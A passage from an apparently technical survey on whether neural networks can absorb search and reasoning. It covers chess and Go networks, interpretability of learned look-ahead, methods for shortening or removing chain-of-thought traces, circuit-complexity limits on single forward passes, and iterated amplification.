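| AlphaZero-style, Hex 13×13 | 800 simulations | 269 | 18% |
| AlphaZero-style, Hex 9×9 | 800 simulations | 123 | 33% |

The rows come from different tournaments and different amounts of search, so they give only a rough ordering. The Hex figures are probably too low, because each pair of players started from every possible first move, and many of those moves give one side a large advantage regardless of who is playing.

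The bare chess networks in the table played the move with the highest policy probability. A network can instead use its value estimate $v$ to evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best result. This looks one move ahead and takes about 30 forward passes in a typical chess position. This method recovered 215 of AlphaZero's 693 points and 126 of Leela's 566.

Anthony and colleagues also measured how much search added as a 9×9 Hex network trained. An 800-simulation tree search added 481 points early in training, 244 about halfway through, and 171 at the end. We would expect this gap to shrink if the network were absorbing the results of search. But 9×9 Hex is also small enough for programs to play perfectly, so search has less room to improve on a strong network.

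### Grandmaster chess from Stockfish's evaluations

The networks in AlphaZero and Leela were trained to guide a search. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how strong a network could be if it was trained to play without one. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. They then trained a network to predict these evaluations, expressed as a percentage chance of winning. The network scores every legal move and plays the best one, which takes about 30 forward passes in a typical position.

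The 270-million-parameter network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the chess site Lichess. It can't have memorised its games, since nearly every game soon reaches positions that have never occurred before. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

But its rating against other chess programs on the same site was only 2299. The researchers suggest several reasons. Humans tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more fully.

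The network was bad at finishing won games. When several moves all scored close to 100%, the scores didn't favor the quickest win, and the network could switch between plans without completing one. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five all scored above 99%, so the network had some help from an engine. Its input also left out earlier positions in the game, so it could stumble into a draw by repetition.

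Even with this help, the network was 412 Elo points weaker than its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move, which gives it an expected score of about 9% against Stockfish. It failed 4.6% of the puzzles, while Stockfish failed 0.2%.

A larger network might close the gap, but gains slowed as the network grew. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added about 60 points per doubling, and going from there to 270 million added 40. At those rates, the network would need at least 30 billion parameters to match its teacher. Adding layers also helped only up to a point. Among small networks with equal numbers of parameters, the share of puzzles solved rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell back to 79.5% with 32.

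In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) also trained a model partly on Stockfish's evaluations. It has 2.7 billion parameters, ten times as many as the network of Ruoss and colleagues. In the tournament Schultz and colleagues ran, the larger model was rated 2923 without search and the smaller one 2926. The comparison isn't quite fair to the larger model, which also had to learn three other games and keep track of the board in text.

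Better network design has done more. Leela's older networks were convolutional, so in each layer a square exchanged information only with its neighbours. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), a post by Leela's developers, explains that these networks often missed ideas involving distant squares. In a transformer, the design that language models use, any square can exchange information with any other. Matovic's *Lc0 Blog Post* quotes the developers' finding that the policy of BT4, their strongest transformer at the time, was nearly 300 points stronger than that of their best convolutional network. So a single forward pass can capture some of what earlier networks failed to absorb.

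### Looking ahead inside one forward pass

A network that plays well without search may have learned thousands of rules of thumb about what good positions look like, or it may work out future moves internally, as a search does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found signs of internal look-ahead in one of Leela's transformers, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters.

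They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should need information about h4 to choose the move to g6. This network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so the researchers could test the idea directly:

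- They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. When they did this in a middle layer for the square of White's next move, such as h4, the correct first move typically lost enough probability to fall from 50% to 13%. The most important of the 61 squares with no special role had less than a third of the effect, measured in log odds.
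- They found a link that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting this one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. It could cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or lower.
- They trained a simple program to read the network's internal numbers, and it identified the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

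In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found more parts of the same network that help it look ahead.

The experiments show that the network can represent a line of play a few moves long, but not that it compares many lines, as a search does. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely, and don't claim that the network uses it in every position.

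Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the same Leela network would play if it stopped after each layer. Playing strength rose quickly over the first few layers, barely changed in the middle and then climbed steeply. The network had a rating of 1082 after its eleventh layer, 1670 after its fourteenth and 2268 after all fifteen.

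In thousands of puzzles, which the researchers call "forgotten", a middle layer had the correct move but the final output did not. In 87% of the 8,648 they studied closely, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working, but the later layers overrode it by shifting the output toward safe moves. When the researchers reduced this shift by adjusting the numbers in one late layer, the network solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles without retraining.

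Sandmann and colleagues then ran Leela's training search on the same puzzles. On average, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits. So training would have taught the network the right move if these positions had come up, but they almost certainly never did. Safe moves are usually best in ordinary games, and the network also favored them in these unusual positions, where they were wrong.

### What networks fail to absorb

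Networks trained in this way are generally weak on rare positions. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero networks of many sizes on Connect Four and compared their evaluations with the true results of perfect play. The networks made larger errors on positions that came up less often, even though these were mostly late in the game and easier for a conventional program to solve. How often a position came up therefore affected the errors more than how hard it was to solve.

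Larger networks made smaller errors in Connect Four. But in Checkers and the African game Oware, networks above a certain size became weaker players. Games in both often converge on the same few endings, so unimportant late positions are among the most frequent in training. The larger networks evaluated these late positions better, but evaluated the more important early positions worse.

*When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of one skill passes from a search into a network. The skill was answering an immediate threat, in Go and in Gomoku, where the aim is to get five stones in a row. The researchers added a few hand-written rules that spotted such threats and steered the search towards the defence. The network never received the rules' output, so it could learn from them only through the search's visit counts and the games that followed. The researchers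 then tested networks with the rules switched on or off.

| Rules in training | Rules in the test | Gomoku: threats answered | Go: threats answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Off | On | 100% | 99.4% |
| On | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| On | On | 100% | 99.6% |

Training with the rules gave the Gomoku network about 15% of the improvement that the rules provide, and the Go network about 34%. These are estimates of $c$, the share of a search's gain that the student keeps, for one narrow skill. They may be low because the training was very short. The Go networks played about 1,300 games each, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 29 million.

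Every test also ran a search of 32 simulations, so these results measure the network and the search together. Without the search, the probability that the network's policy gave to correct tactical moves rose from 0.3% to 24% in Go, but only from 2.5% to 3.4% in Gomoku. In Gomoku, then, the small search must have turned a slight change in the policy's preference into a different move.

The skill also didn't carry over to unfamiliar kinds of threat. In one Gomoku run, training with the rules improved the network's defence by 17 percentage points on familiar kinds and by about one point on unfamiliar ones. With the rules switched on, the same network answered 97% of the unfamiliar threats. The network had mostly learned the particular patterns it had practised, whereas a written rule applies wherever its conditions hold.

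Ladders in Go are hard for a different reason. A ladder begins when one player threatens to capture some stones. The other player extends them by one stone, and the first player renews the threat from the other side. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge and are captured, or reach a friendly stone that saves them. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide whether the first move was good. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a Go forum post, xela says that reading a ladder can take about 60 moves.

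Human beginners learn ladders early because almost every move is forced, so they can follow the sequence one step at a time. A search can do the same, adding one position to the tree with each simulation. Following 60 forced moves therefore takes at least 60 simulations, a small part of the 1,600 that AlphaGo Zero runs per move. Without search, the network has to predict the outcome in a fixed number of layers, however long the ladder is.

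Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in training, even though it had search. Its early policy probably gave the forced moves too little probability for the search to follow them to the end. Networks do eventually learn something about ladders. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) traced ladder evaluation in another Go network, Leela Zero, to a very small set of components. That looks like a specialised shortcut, which may not help with other long forced sequences.

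### Trading training for search

If a network can absorb what search finds, more training should reduce the search a program needs. Jones measured this trade-off between training and search with about 200 AlphaZero-style networks that played Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and played each against the others on its board size, for a total of about 700 million games. The best versions matched a program that plays these boards perfectly.

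All the networks trained with a search of 64 positions. For the 9×9 board, Jones tested saved versions with searches of 1 to 512 positions, where a search of one position is just the bare network. The main finding is that ten times more training computation can replace about fifteen times more search with no loss of strength. This held down to the bare network.

Suppose a network trained with $10^{15}$ operations needs to search 225 positions per move to reach a certain strength. With $10^{16}$ training operations it would need to search 15, and with $10^{17}$ it would need to search 1.

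The extra training takes far more computation than removing the search saves on each move. Jones found that a network with 500,000 parameters, which uses about 500,000 operations per position, is enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board. If both versions in the example use a network of that size, removing the search saves about 110 million operations per move. The extra training takes about $10^{17}$ operations, so it reduces total computation only after about 900 million moves. A company that serves a model to millions of people might reach that number, but search is the better choice for someone with one important problem to solve.

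Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones suggests that this is because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions it may meet. The forgotten chess puzzles fit this explanation, since search can work on any position, however rare, but a network must already have learned about similar ones.

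Jones also found that, for any fixed network, strength rose slowly at first as the search grew, then quickly, and then levelled off. On a 9×9 board, it levelled off partly because nothing can beat perfect play. A better-trained network reached a higher level with the same amount of search.

In 19×19 Go, perfect play is much further away. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt AlphaZero for Go and found that doubling the search still added about 200 points, even with their fully trained network. They concluded that the network was too small to absorb more. But a large gain from search shows only that the network hasn't absorbed the results, not why it hasn't, so longer training might also have helped.

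Jones's exchange rate may not hold in Go or chess, where nobody has trained a bare network to match a strong search. The computation needed for perfect play in Hex rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that continued, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much as a 9×9 one. A network may therefore be able to absorb search completely in large games in principle, but require far too much computation to do so in practice.

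### A model that writes out its search

Schultz and colleagues tried another way to put search into a network, by training it to carry out the search in text. They started with their 2.7-billion-parameter model, which can already list the legal moves in a position, estimate each one's chance of winning and write down the board after a move. They then trained it further on written search trees, with evaluations from Stockfish. Given the number of moves to consider at each step and the number of steps to look ahead, the model writes out the most promising moves, the positions they lead to and the replies, then uses the results to choose its move.

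In one example, the model first preferred a move to d6. After writing out the consequences of its three best candidates, it found a capture on g6, the only winning move. The tree it wrote had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 sampled positions. Its rating rose steadily as it wrote larger trees, although the researchers tested only small ones, with up to four moves at each step and two steps ahead.

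This model has learned the method of search, which is different from absorbing the results. It needs no outside program to manage the search tree, but how well it plays still depends on how much it writes, as with any reasoning trace.

The researchers also ran the original model with an ordinary search program, which allowed much larger search trees. The model's estimated rating rose from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000. Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 50 points, far less than the 200 in Go, but there was no sign that the gains had stopped.

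## Can long written reasoning be shortened or removed?

Written reasoning plays a similar role in a language model to search in a chess program. Researchers have trained models to work without any written steps on a few narrow tasks, such as multiplying nine-digit numbers. They have also cut general models' reasoning traces by more than half on easy maths problems without losing accuracy, but the same training has lowered accuracy on harder problems.

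### Deleting the steps during training

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, taught long multiplication to GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers. They then took the written working away a little at a time:

1. The model learns to write the full working and then the answer. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. It writes each number with the lowest digit first, which makes carrying easier.
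2. The researchers delete the first token of the working from the training examples and continue training. The model now has to produce the second token without having written the first.
3. They keep deleting from the front, at a rate of eight tokens per pass through the data, until only the question and the answer remain.

The final model, trained by deleting the working from the beginning, was almost as accurate as one that writes everything out. Deleting from the end did much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that early steps are easier for the network to absorb because it can spread them over all the positions of the question.

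| Problem | Tokens of working | All steps written | Steps gradually deleted | Trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits | 46 | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| 5 × 5 digits | 74 | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 7 × 7 digits | 148 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 9 × 9 digits | 246 | 100% | 99% | 0% |

When multiplying nine-digit numbers, the model ran 11 times faster without writing out the intermediate steps. It still spread the multiplication over several forward passes, one for each digit of the answer.

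The method takes a lot of training compute and is unreliable. At eight tokens per pass, deleting 246 tokens takes 31 passes through 808,000 examples, and deleting a modern trace of 6,000 tokens would take 750 passes. Of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random seed, one learned to multiply without written reasoning and the other failed. On eleven-digit numbers, the model never succeeded without any written reasoning, but with part of it deleted, the model was still right more than 70% of the time and ran four times as fast.

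Deng and colleagues also tried GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The results were more mixed.

| Model | All steps written | Steps gradually deleted | Trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 35% | 17% |
| Phi-3, 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| Mistral, 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |

Writing out steps raised Mistral's score by 30 points, and gradually deleting those steps preserved 13 points of the gain. For Phi-3, it preserved 3 of 46 points. The deleted steps were also very short, typically 24 tokens of bare equations. The experiments therefore don't show that a model can absorb the thousands of tokens that a current reasoning model writes for a competition problem.

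### Training on the answers alone

A simpler approach is to let a model reason slowly, keep only its answers and train the same model to give them immediately. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried this with Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from Meta. Their title borrows the psychologists' names for deliberate and automatic thinking. The procedure needs no correct answers from outside:

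1. The model answers each question by a slow method, such as rephrasing the question first or reasoning step by step.
2. It does this several times, or with the question slightly rearranged. The researchers drop questions on which the answers disagree too much.
3. They throw away the intermediate text and fine-tune the model on the questions and final answers.

The slow method differed by task. In the table's judging task, the model picks the better of two replies, and the score is its agreement with human judges.

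| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | After training | Tokens, slow method | Tokens, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 | 26 |
| Tracking a coin through flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 | 50 |
| Trivia questions with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 | 56 |
| Judging replies | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 | 4 |
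| GSM8K word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 | 18 |

The judging result is the most impressive because the model used four tokens instead of two thousand and agreed with people more often. In the slow method, the model lists criteria, scores the replies on each and averages the scores. The scores on different criteria do not depend on one another, and a network can learn to weigh many features of a text at once.

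On the last-letter task, the trained model did far better than its own slow method, partly because the filter removed many wrong answers. Without the filter, it reached 87.5%. Training on filtered direct answers, with no slow reasoning, raised the score from 30.0% to 69.5%, so more than half the improvement came from practising the task.

The method failed completely on the word problems. Yu and colleagues had only 7,461 training questions, and 43% of the answers they trained on were wrong. Deng and colleagues trained Mistral directly on the answers to about 378,000 problems, and it reached 38% accuracy. The amount and quality of data may explain much of the failure, but even with fifty times as many problems, direct answers scored 30 points lower than written steps.

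### Bigger steps need more examples

Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, measured what is lost by leaving steps out of the training text. They created chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications in which every result is a number from 0 to 22, and wrote the solutions in three ways. One version showed every operation and result, another combined two or four operations into a single line, and the third left out most of the operations.

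The researchers trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on chains of 8, 16 and 24 operations, then tested them on chains of 32 to 104. Models of every size needed more training to reach the same accuracy when each step covered more operations. When they repeated 6,000 examples 64 times, models trained on combined operations improved, while models trained on solutions with missing operations got worse, probably because they memorised the examples.

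A model trained on steps of two operations also learned each pair as a single unit. It could solve long chains with an even number of operations, but it did little better than guessing on odd-length chains, which leave one operation over. Reinforcement learning on odd-length chains, with a reward only for the correct final answer, taught it to take a single operation at a time. Fine-tuning a model to write shorter traces may therefore remove the flexibility that the separate steps provided, and reinforcement learning may bring the steps back.

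Other successors to the work of Deng and colleagues keep the intermediate steps but don't write them out in words. In Coconut, a method that *SIM-CoT* (2025) discusses, the model feeds its internal numbers back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Coconut's training signal comes only from the final answer, and *SIM-CoT* makes training more stable by adding a signal for each intermediate step. These models write less, but they still reason over several consecutive passes through the network rather than in one. People also can't read the steps anymore.

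### Training a model to be brief

Most recent work tries to shorten reasoning traces rather than remove them. *CRISP* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) relies on a model's existing ability to be briefer when asked. It uses on-policy distillation with one model as both teacher and student. The student writes solutions to maths problems with no special instruction. The teacher, which grades each word, is a copy of the same model with an added instruction to solve the problem concisely. After every 50 updates, a copy of the improved student replaces the teacher.

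The student gradually writes as if it had received the instruction, and each new teacher is a little briefer than the last. Training requires neither correct answers nor a target length. The researchers released models trained for only 99 updates, so the teacher had changed about once.

Hugging Face's *CRISP* page, where the researchers released the models, gives these results for Qwen3-8B with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per answer.

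| Test | Original accuracy | Accuracy with the instruction only | Tokens saved | Accuracy after CRISP | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.7% | 95.6% | 39% | 95.7% | 57% |
| AIME 2024 | 76.2% | 74.2% | 20% | 72.9% | 33% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.4% | 62.1% | 14% | 58.8% | 28% |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.5% | 56.8% | 30% | 58.5% | 36% |

On MATH-500, more than half of the trace was unnecessary. On AIME 2025, the model used 28% fewer tokens but scored 12 points lower. Because it failed more often, it used only 14% fewer tokens per correct answer. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 6 points lower on the same test, so the drop is probably not due to chance.

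The researchers also gave the teacher a gentler instruction, to keep case analysis and a final check on hard problems. The 8B model then scored 65.8% on AIME 2025 and used 17% fewer tokens. On MATH-500 it again lost no accuracy, but used only 32% fewer tokens.

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 9 to 16 points on MATH-500 for the 8B and 14B models, but on the Hugging Face page the 8B model gains nothing and the 14B model gains 3.3 points. A tighter limit on answer length in the paper's tests could explain the difference. A model that reaches the limit before answering gets the problem wrong, so training that shortens the trace would raise the score even if the reasoning is no better.

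In *Better Starts, Better Ends*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited answers to 8,192 tokens. The original Qwen3-8B then solved 38.3% of AIME 2024, about half its score with 30,000 tokens.

In CRISP, the teacher can only give feedback on text the student has written, so if the student is already rambling, even a concise teacher can only improve the next word. Dong and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a stage before CRISP. The model is told to write one concise solution to each problem, the researchers keep the solutions with correct answers, and the model trains on them without the instruction to be concise.

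On MATH-500, this cut the average answer from 3,099 to 1,115 tokens and raised accuracy from 86.2% to 92.0%. In the same tests, the team's own version of CRISP reached 89.6% with 2,102 tokens. The new method is clearly better when space for the answer is limited. But its 92.0% is still below the original model's 95.7% with more room, and on AIME 2024 the gap is 18 points. The two teams scored answers differently, so these comparisons are rough.

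### Waste and necessary steps

A reasoning trace can be long because the model repeats itself, or because it needs to try several ideas before one works. In both cases the correct solution may be short, so one option is to train a model on the solution alone.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7B student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 on 100 problems that the student sometimes solved. Without help, it was right 30% of the time and wrote 13,054 tokens on average. When given a full correct solution, it was right 98% of the time and wrote 1,873 tokens on average. Its use of words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", fell from 183 per answer to 9.

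The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 of its own correct answers of each kind.

| Training answers | Typical length | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Written unaided | 12,000 tokens | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution in view | 2,000 tokens | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

All of the training answers were correct, but training on the short ones cut the model's AIME score by more than half. A writer who can see the solution doesn't need to explore or check, and the model learned to write just as confidently when it had no solution to rely on. The teacher in CRISP never sees the answer, which may be why CRISP does much less damage.

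The harm depends on the subject and on how varied the problems are. In chemistry, training with a teacher that had seen the solution made answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues argue that a confident style works when training covers a narrow range of tasks and the test uses similar ones. On unfamiliar problems, the model needs to detect that an approach is failing.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a more direct test of expressions of doubt. The researchers trained four models on 800 traces that the models had generated themselves with such expressions suppressed. DeepSeek's 7B student then solved 9 AIME 2024 problems, down from 15, and corrected its own mistakes less often. The other three models also got worse, but they had solved only four or five problems before the training.

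Li, Cao and colleagues found that removing sentences with words such as "wait" from long traces did little harm. They kept the rest of each trace, including the dead ends and changes of approach, so the words themselves probably matter less than the exploration that goes with them.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, are more optimistic about compression. They showed their 3B student the teacher's long solutions to 568 problems it had failed, and it could write at least one valid shorter version for 550 of them. They infer that most of the extra length in the teacher's text is wording. But condensing a solution is much easier than finding one, so the teacher may have needed the extra length to solve the problem.

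A simple penalty on length can cut too much reasoning, because a short wrong answer may earn a higher reward than a longer correct one. BRIDGE guards against this by letting only correct answers earn a bonus for being short. The student's answers to GSM8K problems became 27% shorter and also more accurate.

Several other methods from 2026 try to shorten reasoning only where the model can do without it. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) describes a length penalty that applies only to problems the model has already mastered. The researchers stop the compression before accuracy collapses, then train for accuracy again. In *Anti-Length Shift* (2026), the penalty applies only to unusually long answers to problems that the model solved in every attempt. This reduced token use on AIME 2024 by 78% and raised accuracy. *Think Less,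 Locally* (November 2026) describes training a model to decide at each point in a trace whether to conclude or continue.

The 78% reduction shows that traces for hard problems can also contain a lot of waste. Training for uniformly short traces removes some useful steps too, because nothing in the objective separates them from the waste.

### What one forward pass can compute

Even perfect training could not remove every kind of written step. Each layer of a network can use only the results of the layers below it, so a network with 60 layers has 60 stages in which one result can depend on another. A layer can do a lot of work in parallel, at every position in the text, but this doesn't add stages. Each word the model writes adds another pass through the layers, so a trace of 6,000 words gives the network up to 360,000 stages.

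*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models work out an answer before they write the steps. One of the tasks, parity, asks whether a particular digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Without written steps, the models did little better than guessing. When the models did write steps, the researchers trained small programs to predict the final answer from the network's internal numbers at each point. The accuracy of these predictions stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%, so the model was using the written steps to calculate the answer rather than to explain one it already had.

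Xu and colleagues connect such failures with a theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. The theorem assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network is limited and can grow only slowly as the input gets longer. Under that assumption, a circuit of fixed depth can compute anything that a transformer of fixed depth computes in one pass, and the circuit's size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate in the circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Complexity theorists call the problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

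Multiplication is in TC⁰, so GPT-2 Small's success doesn't conflict with the theorem. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 single-digit products, but none depends on another, and the additions and carries can also be done quickly in parallel. Parity is in TC⁰ too, because TC⁰ circuits can count. The models' failure on parity without written steps therefore reflects what they had learned, not the limit that Merrill and Sabharwal proved.

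### A thousand shuffles

Suppose someone shuffles five cards 1,000 times, and each shuffle is a known rearrangement, such as "swap the top two cards" or "move the top card to the bottom". A person would normally find the final order by applying the shuffles one after another, which takes 1,000 steps.

But two shuffles in a row always amount to a single shuffle. With three cards in the order a, b, c, swapping the top two gives b, a, c, and moving the top card to the bottom then gives a, c, b. The pair has the same effect as swapping the last two cards. Anyone can work that out without knowing the order of the cards beforehand, so many people could combine different pairs at the same time. The number of shuffles left after each round is

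$$1000 \to 500 \to 250 \to 125 \to 63 \to 32 \to 16 \to 8 \to 4 \to 2 \to 1$$

Ten rounds are enough. Both methods combine shuffles about a thousand times, so the total work hardly changes, but the longest chain of dependent steps shrinks by a factor of 100. In general, $n$ shuffles need about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so doubling the number of shuffles adds only one round.

A transformer can work on many pairs in the same layer. If each round takes two layers, a 20-layer network could in principle combine 1,000 shuffles in a single pass, and a 40-layer network could combine a million. So a long written chain doesn't prove that a problem needs many sequential steps. Neither does a trace in which a model tries five approaches in turn, since the attempts might not depend on one another.

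The trick works because the combined shuffle is as easy to write down as either of the originals. Many processes can't be combined so compactly. A program with 100 bits of memory can be in $2^{100}$ states, and a table showing where two steps lead from each of them would be far too large to store. Unless the program has some special structure, the only known way to find its final state is to run it.

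### Proofs, conjectures and typical problems

Some of these limits are theorems, while others rest on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| One pass through a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ | Proved, for limited precision |
| With enough written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time | Proved by Merrill and Sabharwal |
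| About $\log_2 n$ rounds are enough to combine $n$ shuffles | Proved |
| No fixed number of layers is enough to combine any number of shuffles of five cards | Conjectured |
| Some problems that a computer solves in polynomial time have no short parallel solution | Conjectured |

The conjecture about cards rests on David Barrington's proof in the 1980s that combining shuffles of five cards is as hard as any problem in NC¹. NC¹ is a class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If a fixed number of layers were enough to combine the shuffles, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Researchers doubt that they are the same but have not proved that they differ.

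The last conjecture, P ≠ NC, has a similar basis. A large logic circuit, in which the output of each gate feeds into later gates, is easy to evaluate gate by gate, but nobody knows a general method that needs only a few parallel rounds. Such a method would give a short parallel solution to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The conjecture is that no such method exists. If it is true, some long chains of reasoning cannot be compressed into a few rounds, however well anyone trains the network.

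These limits concern methods that must be right on every input, however long. A model could still skip many steps and be right on most of the problems people give it. For example, perfect play in chess generalized to boards of any size provably takes exponential time, but a network without search plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level, with occasional mistakes.

Training may also fail to find a shortcut that exists. In the arithmetic chains of Matsutani and colleagues, each operation turns one of 23 numbers into another, so two operations can be combined into one, as two shuffles can. The models still needed more examples to learn the combined steps than the separate ones.

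## Does repeating search and distillation keep producing stronger models?

In board games and formal mathematics, where a program can check every result, repeating search and distillation has kept improving models over long training runs. Language models that write their own questions and mark their own answers have usually improved for a few rounds, then levelled off or got worse. People hoped that gains from repeated search and distillation could compound outside games before today's reasoning models existed, and Paul Christiano worked out one version of this idea in detail while at OpenAI.

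### Christiano's loop

Christiano wanted to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for one person to answer or even to judge, such as which economic policy to adopt. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the method iterated amplification. A person, H, works with several copies of a model, X:

1. H receives a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
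2. Copies of X answer the smaller questions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give that final answer directly, without the breakdown.

The first three steps amplify X, and the fourth distils the result back into it. A critic's post, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, writes the loop as

$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distil}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

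where $A_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds. At first the model's answers are useless, so it can learn only what H can answer alone. Once it can handle simple questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns to answer those.

One of the test tasks shows how the gains could compound. A rule moves 64 items to new positions, and the model must find where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 64 times. Suppose H asks where the item is after half the repetitions, then asks where the other half would take an item from that position. If the model can handle 32 repetitions, H can use it to answer for 64, and the model can then learn to answer for 64 directly. Each round doubles the number of repetitions the model can handle, so six rounds take it from 1 to 64.

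If H always asks two smaller questions and the model copies every result perfectly, after ten rounds the model gives the answer that 1,023 people would reach by splitting up the work. But if all 1,023 judgements have to be right and each is right 99.9% of the time, the final answer is right only 36% of the time.

The loop works like expert iteration without an outside verifier. Only the way H splits up questions and combines the results defines a good answer. The method could therefore apply to questions that no program can check, but it has no independent way to detect when the model has gone wrong.

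Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human who splits up questions. The model learned all five almost as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, these tasks were easy to split, and the researchers say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

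### Gwern's argument about o1

In a forum comment in January 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, Gwern Branwen argued that much of the point of a model like o1 was to generate training data for the next model. When o1 eventually found a right answer, OpenAI could remove the dead ends and train the successor on the rest of the solution. The successor would then make better guesses from the start, so its own search could solve harder problems.

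Gwern cited Jones's work on Hex, in which search raised playing strength quickly but then levelled off for any fixed network. Further progress then needs a better network, and the search results are good training data for one. An answer that takes a thousand times the normal computation today might take a hundred times after one round of distillation, then ten times, and eventually no more than usual. Gwern expected companies to keep their strongest models as private teachers and sell small models distilled from them.

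Gwern was speculating about OpenAI's methods, since outsiders did not know how the company had got from o1 to o3. He was trying to explain why OpenAI's staff had become so optimistic, and relied on their public remarks, the models OpenAI had released and the history of AlphaGo.

Gwern also doubted that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence or was about to. Gwern thought this kind of training might be a trick that raises benchmark scores once, after which progress returns to its earlier pace. Ruling that out would require evidence that the training clearly improves models on very different tasks.

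Cleaning up the solutions may also be riskier than Gwern assumed. Kim, Luo and colleagues later found that a model's AIME score fell by more than half after training on short, correct solutions that contained no exploration. A successor trained only on cleaned-up solutions might lose the habits that let o1 find them.

### Who sets the problems and marks the answers?

Another participant in the thread asked where the feedback would come from. A chess game has a clear result, and a computer can run a program or check a formal proof. There is no comparable check for a book summary or a proof written in English. Without a reliable check, a model that thinks for longer might replace a good first answer with a worse one.

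Repeated search and distillation could use a second model to judge which steps lead towards a correct answer. The judge's mistakes limit how far this process can improve a model, but it can probably still produce one that solves problems the judge can't, because recognising a good solution is often easier than finding one.

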